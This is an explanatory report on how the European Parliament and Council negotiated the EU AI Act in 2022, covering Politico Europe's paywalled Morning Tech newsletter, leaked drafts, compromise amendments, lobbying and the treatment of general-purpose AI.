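# Politico Europe's Morning Tech and the AI Act in 2022: How Parliament and Council Bargained

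## What was Morning Tech, and what was it reporting on?

Morning Tech was the daily technology newsletter that Politico's European edition sent to subscribers of Politico Pro, its paid news service. It covered technology policy in Brussels, where one of the largest bills under negotiation in 2022 was the AI Act, the European Union's draft law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, had presented the draft on 21 April 2021. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, where ministers of the 27 member states amend and adopt laws, then had to agree on a single text. In 2022 each was still working out its own position. The Parliament's lead negotiators produced a first draft in April, and their colleagues spent the rest of the year bargaining over it. In the Council, the Czech government took the chair in July and issued repeated redrafts until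 ministers adopted a common position on 6 December. This account of the talks draws on official documents and other reporting, not on any edition of Morning Tech.

### Politico Pro and its readers

Politico started in the United States in 2007 and opened its European edition in April 2015, in a joint venture with the German publisher Axel Springer. The main website was free, and part of the revenue was to come from Politico Pro, modelled on a service that Politico had sold to American professionals since 2011. *Politico launches subscription news service in Europe*, a notice from the media trade body FIPP, gave 18 May 2015 as Pro's starting date and technology, health care and energy as its first subjects. *Politico introduces paid-for ‘professional’ subscription services to Europe five months after launch* (Turvill, 2015) dates the paid subscriptions to that September. Subscribers got early-morning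 newsletters, email alerts through the day and longer analysis articles. Brussels Playbook, the general morning newsletter, stayed free and went to nearly 40,000 readers at seven o'clock every weekday, according to FIPP's *Politico introduces subscription model in Europe*.

*Politico hires Kayali to cover tech in Europe* (Roush, 2018) describes Morning Tech as a daily newsletter for subscribers to Pro, the paid service. The reporter Laura Kayali contributed to it in Brussels between September and December 2015, so it goes back at least to the first months of Pro.

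Politico sold Pro to organisations, and the smallest package covered five users and one policy area. It would not disclose its European prices in 2015, though Turvill reported that American subscribers were paying between $10,000 and $300,000. By March 2016 more than 200 organisations had signed up in Europe, paying an average of about €7,000 a year, according to Digiday's *In a year, Politico Europe grows to a 45-person newsroom*. Two years later €7,000 was the entry price and the biggest clients paid low six figures. By then there were 12 Pro products, with technology separate from "data and digitization", according to Digiday's *Half of Politico Europe’s revenues come from paid subscriptions*. A large proportion of the subscribers were lobbyists, trade-association staff and government affairs professionals. In 2015 Politico's managers had also mentioned interest from government institutions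 and NGOs.

The paywall was still in place in 2022. eco's *Highlights from the Past Week* (2022), a bulletin from the German internet industry's association, labels Politico Pro "paywall" each time it cites the service. Morning Tech's readers that year were therefore usually people whose employers paid for it.

Politico Europe's AI reporters changed during the year. Melissa Heikkilä, whom Talking Biz News had announced as anchor of a separate weekly newsletter, AI: Decoded, joined MIT Technology Review in May, according to a SXSW London biography. *Volpicelli hired by Politico to cover tech in Europe* (Roush, 2022) reported that Politico Europe hired Gian Volpicelli from Wired in August to cover technology.

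### The American newsletter of the same name

Politico's American parent also had a newsletter called Morning Tech, which is easy to confuse with the European one. *Cristiano Lima*, a biography from Silicon Flatirons, describes Lima as a former author of the American newsletter who has reported on congressional debates about competition, privacy and content moderation.

The confusion matters because the American newsletter sometimes covered the AI Act. On 27 September, Bordelon (2022) wrote in *Tech Lobby Urges EU to Avoid Regs on "General AI"* about an industry statement against Czech plans for general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can serve many different purposes. The software lobby BSA, which had put out the statement with nine other industry groups, reproduces the item on its website and credits "Politico Morning Tech". The item almost certainly comes from the Washington newsletter, because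 the link to the original edition has a title about Republicans splitting over antitrust before a House vote, an unlikely lead story for Brussels. It is good evidence that American lobbyists and their press were watching the Czech drafts, but it doesn't show what subscribers in Brussels read that morning.

### How drafts reached the press, and what happened next

A newsletter can charge for news of draft laws because so much of the drafting happens out of public view. Before ministers take a position in the Council, national civil servants review the text in working parties, and then the member states' permanent representatives discuss it in a committee called Coreper. The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, counted more than 150 such preparatory bodies. Their papers may be marked LIMITE, which the Ombudsman defines as "not to be disclosed publicly".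 In February 2018 Emily O'Reilly, then Ombudsman, found that the Council's general practice of not publishing its legislative documents was maladministration, as EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, reported. Complaints about refused access continued, according to a later inquiry, the European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Parliament, the Council of the European Union*.

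Still, a text that goes to officials of 27 governments has a great many readers, and any of them can pass it to a journalist. In September 2022 Politico Pro reported on the latest Czech redraft of the AI Act. eco summarised that report for its own audience, down to changes in the treatment of military research and financial firms, and listed the working party's next meeting on the file for Thursday 22 September. Companies that had never seen the redraft could therefore learn its main points, and call a ministry about them, before the national officials sat down to discuss it. (eco credits Politico Pro in general and does not name Morning Tech.)

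A leak from the Parliament shows more of how this fed back into lobbying. On 21 April 2022 Politico Europe published a leaked copy of the draft report by Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, the Parliament's co-rapporteurs, who led the file. The source is EDRi's *The European Parliament must go further to empower people*, which came out the same day and likewise credits Politico Europe without mentioning a newsletter. EDRi welcomed a partial ban on predictive policing, took credit for new duties on organisations that use risky AI, and set out at length what it still wanted. It also wrote that many of the shadow rapporteurs, who negotiate a file for the other political groups, already favoured a full ban on remote biometric identification in public places, and that Benifei had publicly backed one. He and the shadow rapporteurs could still change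 the text.

The leak probably didn't give much of a head start. MLex's *Predictive policing AI tools to face ban under EU Parliament draft report* (2022), from a rival paid service, has the report attached to an item timed at 15:50 GMT on the same day. Fair Trials' *European Parliament committees support ban on predictive policing and criminal justice AI* says the criminal justice group had also seen a copy before official publication. The period that followed was more useful. Committee members had until 18 May to table amendments, according to AlgorithmWatch's *A Milestone in the AI Act negotiations*, and campaigners used those four weeks. Access Now's *EU Parliament’s draft of AI Act* carries a note dated 4 May saying that groups from across Europe had laid out concrete steps for members to take. Their joint statement, in AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society reacts to EP AI Act draft Report*,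 goes through the draft by amendment number and measures it against nine recommendations that 123 organisations had signed in November 2021. The campaigners had therefore known for months what they wanted, and the draft report showed them where to focus their lobbying.

Whether leaks make access more or less equal is debatable. The environmental law group ClientEarth, writing about the closed talks at the end of the EU process, argued that without public access "only a privileged few" get information unofficially, which gives industry lobbies more influence. A report behind a €7,000 paywall fits that description fairly well. But EDRi could respond to the April leak within hours, and eco passed a paywalled story on to readers who had not paid for it. The practice continued in 2026, when Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* described a Council draft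 that the agency "was able to consult".

### Other publications that followed the file

Politico had several competitors. Euractiv, a Brussels news site that dates from 1999, also reported on leaked drafts, and eco cites its stories without the paywall warning it gives for Politico Pro and the French service Contexte. Agence Europe, which publishes a daily bulletin, followed the Council's calendar closely. Its *Czech Presidency of EU Council specifies European Commission’s means of action* previewed a working-party meeting of 29 September 2022, and its *Artificial intelligence, Czech Presidency of EU Council clarifies certain concepts* followed up on the meeting of 25 October. These bulletins are therefore useful for dating the successive redrafts. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2022), a subscriber article of 1 November, took a broader view and contrasted the Czech push for speed with a Parliament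 that preferred to deliberate longer.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a newsletter on the Act every two weeks. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #19* (2022) summarises the Council's December position in a paragraph and then covers recent papers from lobbies and campaign groups. The newsletter covers less than a daily service, and its publisher had a stake in the outcome, but it was free for anyone to read.

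### What the Commission had proposed

The Commission's draft set heavier rules for riskier uses of AI. The strictest, Article 5, banned four practices. Computer Weekly's *EU lawmakers propose limited ban on predictive policing systems* lists them: systems that distort human behaviour, systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of particular groups, the "scoring" of individuals, and real-time remote biometric identification of people in public places. The scoring ban applied only to public authorities, and critics told the magazine that the draft still allowed such practices in law enforcement.

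Most of the text dealt with the next tier, high-risk AI systems. A system was high-risk if it served as a safety component in a product that already needed outside checks under EU safety law, such as a medical device. It was also high-risk if its use was listed in an annex to the law, under one of eight headings that included employment, education, policing and migration. The Commission could later add uses under the existing headings but could not add a heading, which AlgorithmWatch and its partners thought too rigid for such a fast-moving technology.

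Under the draft, a company that developed software for screening job applicants and sold it under its own name, for example, was the "provider" and had most of the obligations. It had to manage risks, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible and reach suitable levels of accuracy. Before selling the product, it had to complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system met these requirements, and enter the system in a public EU database. The draft called the employer who bought the software the "user" and gave it lighter duties, such as following the instructions. The applicant had no role, and the draft gave people affected by AI systems no right to complain, a gap that campaigners raised throughout 2022.

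Below this, Article 52 listed a few kinds of system whose use had to be disclosed, so that people would know when they were dealing with a chatbot, for example, or looking at a deepfake. The draft had only voluntary codes of conduct for all other AI. Fines for breaking the bans could reach €30 million or 6% of a company's annual turnover, with lower ceilings for lesser breaches.

The scheme depended on knowing what a system was for. That is simple enough with applicant-screening software but much harder with a system that can write, translate or summarise for any customer. This difficulty led to the 2022 argument over general-purpose AI.

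### How each institution reaches a position

In the Parliament, a draft law goes first to a committee. Two committees shared the lead on the AI Act: IMCO (internal market and consumer protection) and LIBE (civil liberties, justice and home affairs). The co-rapporteurs, Benifei for IMCO and Tudorache for LIBE, write a draft report listing proposed changes to the Commission's text. Other members then table amendments. Many of these would change the same provision, so the co-rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs negotiate compromise amendments, each replacing a batch of rival versions. The committees vote, and then the full Parliament votes to decide its position. In April 2022 the committees planned to vote at the end of November, Computer Weekly reported. They missed that date by about half a year. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) records that the joint report was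 tabled for plenary on 22 May 2023.

In the Council, which has no rapporteurs, the member state holding the six-month presidency chairs the work. Slovenia chaired work on the AI Act in late 2021, followed by France and then Czechia. The presidency redrafts the law in response to governments' comments and circulates the result as a compromise text. For the AI Act, that text went to the working party on telecommunications. National officials commented and the presidency redrafted until the differences were small enough for the text to go to Coreper and finally to ministers. If the ministers agree before the Parliament has adopted its position, their agreement is called a general approach and serves as the Council's negotiating mandate.

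Trilogues, the negotiations in which Parliament, Council and Commission settle a final text, can begin only when both Parliament and Council have a mandate. *Investigation of informal trilogue negotiations since the Lisbon Treaty* describes them as standard practice in EU law-making. The negotiators use a four-column table, with the Commission's proposal, the Parliament's position and the Council's position in the first three columns and compromises added to the fourth as the talks go on. An idea that appears in none of the first three columns is hard to introduce at that stage, so anyone who wanted something from the AI Act had good reason to get it into the Parliament's or the Council's draft in 2022. The Council had its position ready that December and then had to wait for the Parliament. The finished law entered into force in August 2024, according to GDN Online.

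## How did the Parliament's two committees bargain?

An early European Parliament briefing on the AI Act lists IMCO as the provisional lead committee and Benifei as sole rapporteur. A dispute over which committee had jurisdiction then delayed the work for months, according to Table.Media's *European Parliament starts negotiations on AI regulation* (2022). The dispute ended in a joint procedure, in which IMCO and LIBE deliberated together and adopted a single report.

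The draft law's legal basis makes that split look fairly natural. The Commission had relied on two articles of the EU treaties, one on the internal market, IMCO's subject, and one on the protection of personal data, LIBE's. Benifei had a simpler explanation for the rare use of co-rapporteurs. Bracy's *A look at European Parliament's AI Act negotiations* quotes him telling a conference in November 2022 that "that's because AI is so complex". He also liked that his group, the Socialists and Democrats (S&D), and Tudorache's liberal group, Renew, were the second and third largest in the Parliament. He called them "almost a majority" together, which was generous, since they held well under half the seats. The largest group, the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), had neither co-rapporteur, so its objections mattered a good deal.

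The shadow rapporteurs had to get their groups' wishes into the co-rapporteurs' texts. IMCO's shadows were Deirdre Clune for the EPP, Svenja Hahn for Renew, Kim Van Sparrentak for the Greens, Kosma Złotowski for the conservative ECR and Kateřina Konečná for The Left. LIBE's negotiators included Axel Voss of the EPP and Sergey Lagodinsky of the Greens.

Five more committees gave opinions: industry (ITRE), legal affairs (JURI), culture and education (CULT), environment and health (ENVI) and transport (TRAN). JURI had the most say of the five. It had exclusive competence over parts of the law such as transparency requirements and human oversight, according to Table.Media's *AI regulation Parliament wants to process dossier in a rush* (2022). Voss wrote JURI's opinion, which gave him two roles in the talks. At the joint meeting of 30 June he spoke once for LIBE and again for JURI.

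### From the first meeting to the draft report

The two committees first met to discuss the AI Act on 25 January 2022, nine months after the Commission proposed it. Members spent two and a half hours questioning Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission department responsible for the proposal. The co-rapporteurs had already described similar aims in a European Parliament press release. Benifei wanted to protect citizens and stimulate "positive innovation", and Tudorache wanted to balance fundamental rights against competitiveness. Members generally welcomed the proposal, but surveillance was already an issue, judging by the headline of Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, surveillance issue debated in European Parliament committee*.

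The two committees held a three-hour hearing on 21 March. The European Parliament's Swedish-language minutes, *Protokoll från sammanträdet den 21 mars 2022* (2022), list speakers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, Sarah Chander of EDRi and a manager from Bitkom, a German digital industry association. The definition of AI was a main topic at the hearing, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs seek to strike a balance on definition of artificial intelligence systems*.

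The draft report, which the European Parliament (2022) dated 20 April, runs to 161 pages and contains 309 amendments. Its explanatory statement describes these as the points on which the co-rapporteurs "could easily agree". There were quite a lot of them. They moved predictive policing from the high-risk list to the list of banned practices. To the high-risk list they added systems that:

- influence voters or count ballots
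- shape children's personal development
- help decide who is eligible for health or life insurance
- sort emergency patients by urgency
- produce deepfakes of real people, or articles that falsely appear to be by a human author

They also added a chapter on remedies for people whose rights an AI system infringes, and proposed that the Commission step in when an infringement affected three or more member states. In response to industry's concerns, they made "error-free" datasets an objective rather than a strict requirement.

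The draft left out a full ban on biometric identification in public places, although Benifei supported one. It also had no amendments on general-purpose AI, according to Open Future's *IMCO LIBE draft report*. An omission could therefore mean that the co-rapporteurs were content with the Commission's text, that they disagreed, or that they hadn't yet got to the subject. IMCO and LIBE used the same method to revise the Act in 2026. According to Agence Europe's *MEPs present first amendments to text on revision of AI Act*, the two new rapporteurs put only what they agreed on into their draft and left the shadow rapporteurs to table the rest.

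CR-online's *European Parliament adopts its position on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) wrongly reported that the Parliament had adopted its position on 20 April 2022. The German legal site seems to have mistaken template text in the draft report for a decision. A draft report opens with the resolution that the full Parliament will be asked to pass at the end, including the words "Adopts its position at first reading". The Parliament voted almost 14 months later.

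### The May debate and 3,000 amendments

Tudorache and Benifei presented the draft to the two committees on 11 May. Tudorache defended the broadest possible definition of AI, arguing that a narrow one would leave gaps in which companies could use AI without oversight. The EPP was more hesitant. Voss warned that the law could hold AI back, and wanted it to concentrate on autonomous systems. Industry and academics had told members that some definitions were complicated, and Clune wanted to rework them. Several members of Benifei's own group, the S&D, announced that they would table amendments to ban biometric recognition in public spaces, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as ‘high risk’*.

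At the same meeting, the committee chairs moved the deadline for amendments from 18 May to 1 June. Table.Media wrote the next day that the delay threatened the co-rapporteurs' ambitious schedule.

Sources differ on how many amendments members tabled. Table.Media's *AI Regulation* (2022) reported more than 3,300, and Bracy gave the same figure, a few hundred more than for the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Agence Europe reported "some 3,000". The minutes of the next joint meeting, the European Parliament's *Protokoll från sammanträdet den 30 juni 2022* (2022), list nine documents of members' amendments but give no total.

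The numbering probably explains the difference. The co-rapporteurs' draft report used numbers 1 to 309. On Parltrack, a site that tracks the Parliament's work, the first amendment listed in *Activities of Axel VOSS related to 2021/0106(COD)* is number 310. If the last number was a little above 3,300, the higher figure includes the co-rapporteurs' amendments, and other members tabled about 3,000. Parltrack lists 491 amendments to the Act under Voss's name.

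The two committees discussed the amendments on 30 June in a 59-minute meeting. "All these amendments show how important this regulation is", Benifei said. Some opinions from other committees were still to come. The European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* (ITRE, 2022) is dated 14 June, but its *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (JURI, 2022) followed only on 12 September.

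### How a compromise amendment worked

The co-rapporteurs grouped the 3,000 amendments by article and sent out their compromises in batches. They started with the law's least controversial parts, hoping to build momentum, according to Ceraulo and Reis (2023) in *CDT Europe's AI Bulletin*, a newsletter from the digital rights group CDT. IAPP's *European Parliament co-rapporteurs circulate compromise amendments for AI Act* (2022), a 30 September notice from an association of privacy professionals, summarises a Euractiv story about a less routine proposal in the early texts. This new article would have extended the Act to AI in the metaverse, provided that users had authenticated avatars and could interact on a large scale.

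By 21 October the co-rapporteurs had reached batch 8, which Table.Media has put online. It starts with Article 70, on the confidentiality of information companies must give the authorities. The heading lists every amendment to the article under three categories. The compromise "covers" an amendment if it takes up the amendment's idea, at least in part. An amendment that "falls" is dropped when the compromise passes. A "parked" amendment waits until the negotiators deal with a related question.

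| Tabled by | Covered | Fall | Parked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-rapporteurs | 271–276 | – | – |
| EPP | 2795, 2799, 2802, 2810, 2811 | 2800, 2804 | – |
| Renew | 2796, 2798, 2803 | – | – |
| S&D | 2806, 2809 | – | 2797 |
| ECR | 2807 | – | – |
| ECR and EPP | – | 2805 | – |
| Greens | – | 2801 | 2808 |
| JURI (opinion) | – | 152 | – |

Members had tabled 17 amendments to this article, in addition to the co-rapporteurs' six and the one from JURI. The compromise covers 11 of the 17, including five from the EPP. The Greens got nothing into the text at this stage, and The Left had not tabled any amendments.

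Notes in the text show which amendments particular phrases came from. A new point on data minimisation, for example, cites amendments 2802 from the EPP, 2803 from Renew and 2807 from the ECR. It says authorities may request only the data they strictly need to assess a risk, and may not keep it longer than necessary. A new paragraph on cybersecurity combines one of the co-rapporteurs' amendments with others from the EPP, Renew and S&D. The EPP also got a reference to the EU directive on trade secrets, and a condition that any exchange of confidential information with countries outside the EU must comply with trade agreements.

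The label "covered" can overstate an amendment's contribution, however. Renew's amendment 2798 is listed as covered, but no note in the article attributes anything to it. The new EU-level body appears in the article's first paragraph as "[AI Board/Office]", in brackets because members were still negotiating what it would be.

Confidentiality was an easy subject, but the compromise on the next article, which dealt with fines, looks more like a trade. It raised the maximum fine for using a banned practice from €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover to €40 million or 7%, and halved the maximum for most other breaches to €10 million or 2%. On that article, 26 of the 72 amendments from members fell. The far-right group Identity and Democracy seems to have been outside the bargaining, since all eight of its amendments listed in the batch fell.

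The two committees considered the compromise amendments in public on 26 October. The European Parliament's *Minutes, Meeting of Wednesday 26 October 2022* (2022) show that the meeting lasted 46 minutes and that eight members spoke. Most of the negotiating must therefore have happened in meetings that left no public minutes.

### The disputes left for last

**The definition of AI.** The definition mattered because any system outside it would escape the whole law. Voss wanted to exclude "more classic software systems" and transparent statistical techniques such as logistic regression. His head of office, Kai Zenner, told Bracy that a narrow definition was their red line, because a broad one would overlap with existing laws. Caterina Rodelli of Access Now replied that a narrow definition would leave out too many harmful uses and create legal uncertainty. By November Tudorache was warning against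 regulating virtually all software, the opposite of the danger he had described in May, and he saw "a good majority" for that view. The Parliament eventually settled on a broad definition in line with that of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Voss could claim some credit, since his amendments had asked for an internationally accepted definition.

The draft report had lengthened the list of high-risk systems, and the EPP and industry wanted to limit what it covered. Zenner gave the example of eye surgery in which AI guides the operation more precisely than a doctor could. The Act would require human oversight, and a doctor who intervened might harm the patient. Alberto Di Felice of the industry association DIGITALEUROPE pointed to lifts, which counted as high-risk although they hardly threaten anyone's fundamental rights. Members on the left wanted assessments of a system's impact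 on fundamental rights, while members on the right wanted risk assessments to list a system's benefits as well. "We are at the start of this conversation", Tudorache said in November, the month the committees had originally planned to vote.

The eventual deal gave something to both sides. Agence Europe's *Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei confident of support from European Parliament* reported that a system would be high-risk only if it posed a "significant" risk, judged by factors such as the severity and duration of the possible harm. In return, the text required a fundamental rights impact assessment, and the high-risk list grew again to include the recommender systems of very large online platforms.

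The Commission had proposed to ban the police from using real-time facial recognition in public places, with exceptions. The co-rapporteurs took up the subject in early October, according to Ceraulo and Reis, and in November Table.Media reported that members from several groups were fighting for a complete ban. Supporters of a complete ban argued that the technology is invasive and makes discriminatory policing worse. Patrick Breyer, a Pirate Party member, later said that allowing it would give authoritarian governments "an unprecedented weapon of oppression". The EPP wanted to let the police use it in real time, for example after a terrorist attack or to find a missing person. Benifei expected "tough negotiations" with the Council, where governments were widening the exceptions for the police.

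A compromise between these positions was hard to find, because a ban with exceptions for terrorism was roughly what the Commission had already proposed and what campaigners were trying to get rid of. The negotiators didn't find one, so they left the question out of the package and let the members vote on it separately.

### The votes of 2023

The end-of-November date passed without a vote. Zenner then expected the committees to vote by mid-March 2023 and the full Parliament by the end of that month. He thought talks with the Council had to finish within the year, because the Parliament faced elections in 2024 and an unfinished law might get stuck. That timetable also slipped by about two months, and the final text added rules on the large models behind systems like ChatGPT.

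IMCO and LIBE adopted the text on 11 May 2023 by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release. The text banned real-time biometric identification in public places outright. It allowed identification from recorded footage only for prosecuting serious crimes, and only with a judge's authorisation. It also banned predictive policing, as the draft report had proposed, and emotion recognition in policing, border control, workplaces and education.

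The EPP tried again to add its exceptions for facial recognition before the plenary vote but failed, according to Biometric Update's *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates*. On 14 June 2023 the full Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. That vote was on the whole text, so the figures overstate agreement on the ban.

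## How did general-purpose AI enter the text?

The AI Act's high-risk rules depended on a system's intended purpose, meaning the use its provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A company that sells access to a language model may describe no particular use in these materials, or it may describe dozens. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, note that general-purpose AI is hard to place in any of the law's risk categories because the categories are based on specific purposes.

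By 2022 many companies were already building on such models. Microsoft was licensing OpenAI's large language model GPT-3 to businesses, which could use it for chatbots, report summaries or marketing copy, according to Williams's *Inside Europe's fight for ethical AI*. One language model could be the basis for several hundred products, according to the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022). The Commission's draft did not mention general-purpose AI.

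Suppose a firm licenses a language model from a large company, uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and sells the tool to employers. Under the Commission's draft, the firm would be the provider and would be responsible for the quality of the training data, even though the large company chose most of that data and the firm probably couldn't inspect it. The draft gave the large company no clear duties.

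### Slovenia's exemption

The first attempt to fill the gap favoured the companies that built the models. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021), which Slovenia circulated on 29 November 2021, added an Article 52a. Under it, selling or using a general-purpose system would not by itself bring that system under the law, because such systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose". Anyone who gave one a high-risk purpose, whether by selling it under their own name, building it into another product or using it, would become the provider. The same applied to open-source systems.

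The recruitment firm would therefore have had all the provider's duties, and the model company would not have had to give it any information. An employer who screened applicants with the language model itself instead of the tool would also have become a provider, with duties meant for software makers.

Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle University, told Williams that the Slovenian text "dumped all the effort and liability on small downstream deployers", who probably could not see or fix the details of the model. *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, was less critical, arguing that the change weakened the Act but also made it possible to write rules for general-purpose systems without burdening other low-risk AI.

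### France's Articles 4a to 4c

The French Council presidency deleted Article 52a six months later. The Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022), dated 13 May, replaced it with Articles 4a to 4c. National officials discussed the new articles on 17 May, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. The text defined a general-purpose AI system as one "intended by the provider to perform generally applicable functions", such as translation, question answering or image and speech recognition, and it included open-source systems.

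If such a system might be used as a high-risk system, or as a component of one, its original provider had to meet a subset of the high-risk duties. Article 4b gives most of them as cross-references to other articles. Written out, they required the provider to:

- manage risks and control the quality of its data
- write technical documentation and keep it for ten years
- supply instructions for use
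- reach suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity
- carry out its own conformity assessment, sign a declaration and affix the CE mark
- register the system and put its own name and contact details on it
- appoint a representative in the EU if it was based elsewhere
- monitor the system after sale, correct faults and show authorities on request that it complied
- cooperate with companies building high-risk products on the system, and give them the information they needed to comply

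The French drafters dealt with the missing purpose by requiring providers of general-purpose systems to consider possible high-risk uses wherever the high-risk rules referred to a system's intended purpose. The model company in the example would have had to consider recruitment, policing, education and migration, even if it had never marketed the model for those uses.

The recruitment firm kept all its duties but gained a right to information from the model company. Edwards thought this "a big improvement" but warned that the protection for trade secrets and confidential business information could make the right almost worthless. The subset also left out human oversight, the requirement that people be able to step in when a system goes wrong, so the recruitment firm in the example would remain responsible for it.

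Small and medium-sized model companies were exempt from Article 4b. Larger ones could avoid it by excluding high-risk uses in their instructions, provided they did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. A company with thousands of customers can nearly always expect some of them to ignore the instructions, so the exception could have been very wide or almost useless, depending on how authorities read this vague condition.

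### The Czech delay

In September the Czech presidency kept general-purpose AI in the law but put off the details. Open Future's *New Czech presidency compromise proposal* (2022) summarised the presidency's third redraft on 23 September. Under that redraft, the high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to general-purpose systems. The Commission would first have to adopt an implementing act, a more detailed measure under the law, setting out how they applied. The Commission would base this on an impact assessment and consider what was technically feasible.

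The Council of the EU's *Fourth Presidency compromise text* (2022), from October, added fines for general-purpose providers who broke the rules. The Czech drafters described their absence from the third redraft as an omission. Otherwise the provisions changed little before ministers adopted them in December, in the Council of the EU's *General approach* (2022). They differed from the French version in several ways:

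| | French text, May 2022 | General approach, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk requirements | A listed subset | The whole chapter, as adapted by the Commission |
| When they apply | With the rest of the law | Once the Commission's act applies; the act is due within 18 months of the law's entry into force |
| Conformity assessment | By the provider itself | By the provider itself |
| Exception for excluded uses | Provider rules out "any" high-risk uses | Provider rules out "all" high-risk uses |
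| Response to misuse | All necessary measures, once there is a statistically significant trend | Necessary and proportionate measures, once the provider learns of misuse |
| Small and medium-sized providers | Exempt | Exempt, unless they have partner or linked companies |

On paper, the general approach was stricter in places. It covered the whole chapter, including human oversight, which the French list had left out. Its use of "all" instead of "any" closed a possible loophole, since a company might have read "any" to mean that it only had to rule out one high-risk use. A start-up with a large corporate shareholder could also lose its exemption.

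But the Commission could adapt every requirement, and most of the model company's duties would not start until it had done so. The recruitment firm would have known its own duties from the law but would have had to wait to learn the model company's. The firm would still have had its right to information, which didn't depend on the Commission's act. The Council explained that an implementing act would let governments "keep the final say" on how the requirements applied, because their representatives vote on such acts.

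### The lobbying

The Future of Life Institute published its paper in the same month as the French text. The institute argued that the companies that create these systems, almost all of them large American or Chinese multinationals, were best placed to assess them. A flaw in one model can spread to every product built on it, and the institute cited research that had found anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3. It also repeated an argument from ALLAI, an organisation that works on responsible AI, that small European firms might have to give up using someone else's model if they had to make it comply.

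The institute wanted stricter rules than France proposed. Its draft articles required an outside body to assess general-purpose systems, and required providers to look for any foreseeable misuse, not only high-risk uses. Benifei also found the French text too weak, and told Williams that general-purpose systems should meet all of the Act's requirements. His and Tudorache's draft report had contained no amendments on the subject, but evidently not because he was content with the Commission's silence. Voss had already suggested a definition close to the institute's in his first draft opinion for Parliament's JURI committee.

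Industry mainly objected that the maker of a general-purpose system doesn't know what its customers will do with it. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, director general of DIGITALEUROPE, said most customers would not use it for anything high-risk, and asked whether they should still "go through all these different requirements". She cited estimates that making a single AI product comply would cost €100,000 to €300,000. Google had proposed that model makers give their business customers information but have no further obligations.

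The Czech delay evidently did not satisfy BSA (2022) and its fellow associations. In a joint statement on 27 September, four days after Open Future's summary of the Czech redraft, they called for general-purpose AI to be left out of the Act altogether. They said including it would overturn the Act's risk-based approach, place "virtually impossible" obligations on low-risk AI and severely harm open-source development.

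BSA had a point about risk, because under the French text a language model that could rank job applicants was covered even if no customer ever used it for that, unless its maker ruled out high-risk uses. The Future of Life Institute answered that an assessment by the maker would reduce the burden on hundreds of companies downstream. Such an assessment works well for matters such as training data, which are largely the same in every product built on the model, but less well for human oversight, which depends on how an employer uses the tool. Edwards conceded that oversight would be "an extremely tough duty" for model makers, though she doubted that their customers could manage it alone either.

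In September 2023, about 15 associations, including BSA, were still asking negotiators not to impose strict requirements on general-purpose systems, according to Agence Europe's *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements* (2023).

### Did ChatGPT catch the legislators unprepared?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Gstrein and colleagues write that the popularity of ChatGPT and similar systems surprised EU legislators in 2023. Critics of the Act often go further and say that ChatGPT blindsided the negotiators.

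Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, disputes the critics' version. He writes that the Future of Life Institute and others had pointed out the gap in a public consultation in August 2021, and that ChatGPT only made it "politically impossible to ignore". Uuk is not a neutral source, since he is the institute's head of European policy and research, its May 2022 paper gives his address as the contact, and his biography says he contributed to shaping the final rules. He also describes the early drafts generously, presenting the Slovenian text as a first hint that general-purpose AI might need its own treatment, although the proposed treatment was an exemption and his own institute proposed the opposite.

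Still, the dates support his account. The member states' permanent representatives approved the general approach on 18 November 2022, 12 days before ChatGPT came out. By then, governments had been redrafting the provisions on general-purpose AI for a year.

Tudorache said in May 2023 that the Council had thought it too early, the previous autumn, to regulate models like ChatGPT, according to Table.Media's *AI rapporteur* (2023). He guessed that quite a few governments had since changed their minds. The 2022 drafts dealt with a model's risks mainly through its possible high-risk uses, such as recruitment or policing, so they gave its maker little reason to test whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Rules on that kind of danger came only after ChatGPT. The 2022 text was therefore not ready for the problem, as the critics say, although they are wrong that nobody had seen it.

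### What became law

In June 2023 the Parliament proposed separate rules for "foundation models", the large models on which other products are built. Negotiators combined these with the Council's provisions in the trilogue that ended that December. A note from the Council of the EU for the last round of talks proposed a new AI Office to supervise the models, while national authorities would supervise AI systems.

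The final law defines a general-purpose AI model by what it can do rather than what its provider intends. The model must display "significant generality" and be able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Its provider's basic duties no longer depend on whether anyone might use the model for a high-risk purpose. According to Uuk, providers must write technical documentation, give downstream developers the information they need, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source providers have only the last two duties, unless their model poses a "systemic risk". Providers of the most capable models, open or closed, must also run evaluations and adversarial tests, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

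These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission had no power to enforce the duties for the first year. Most major providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed a voluntary code of practice that they can use to show compliance. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

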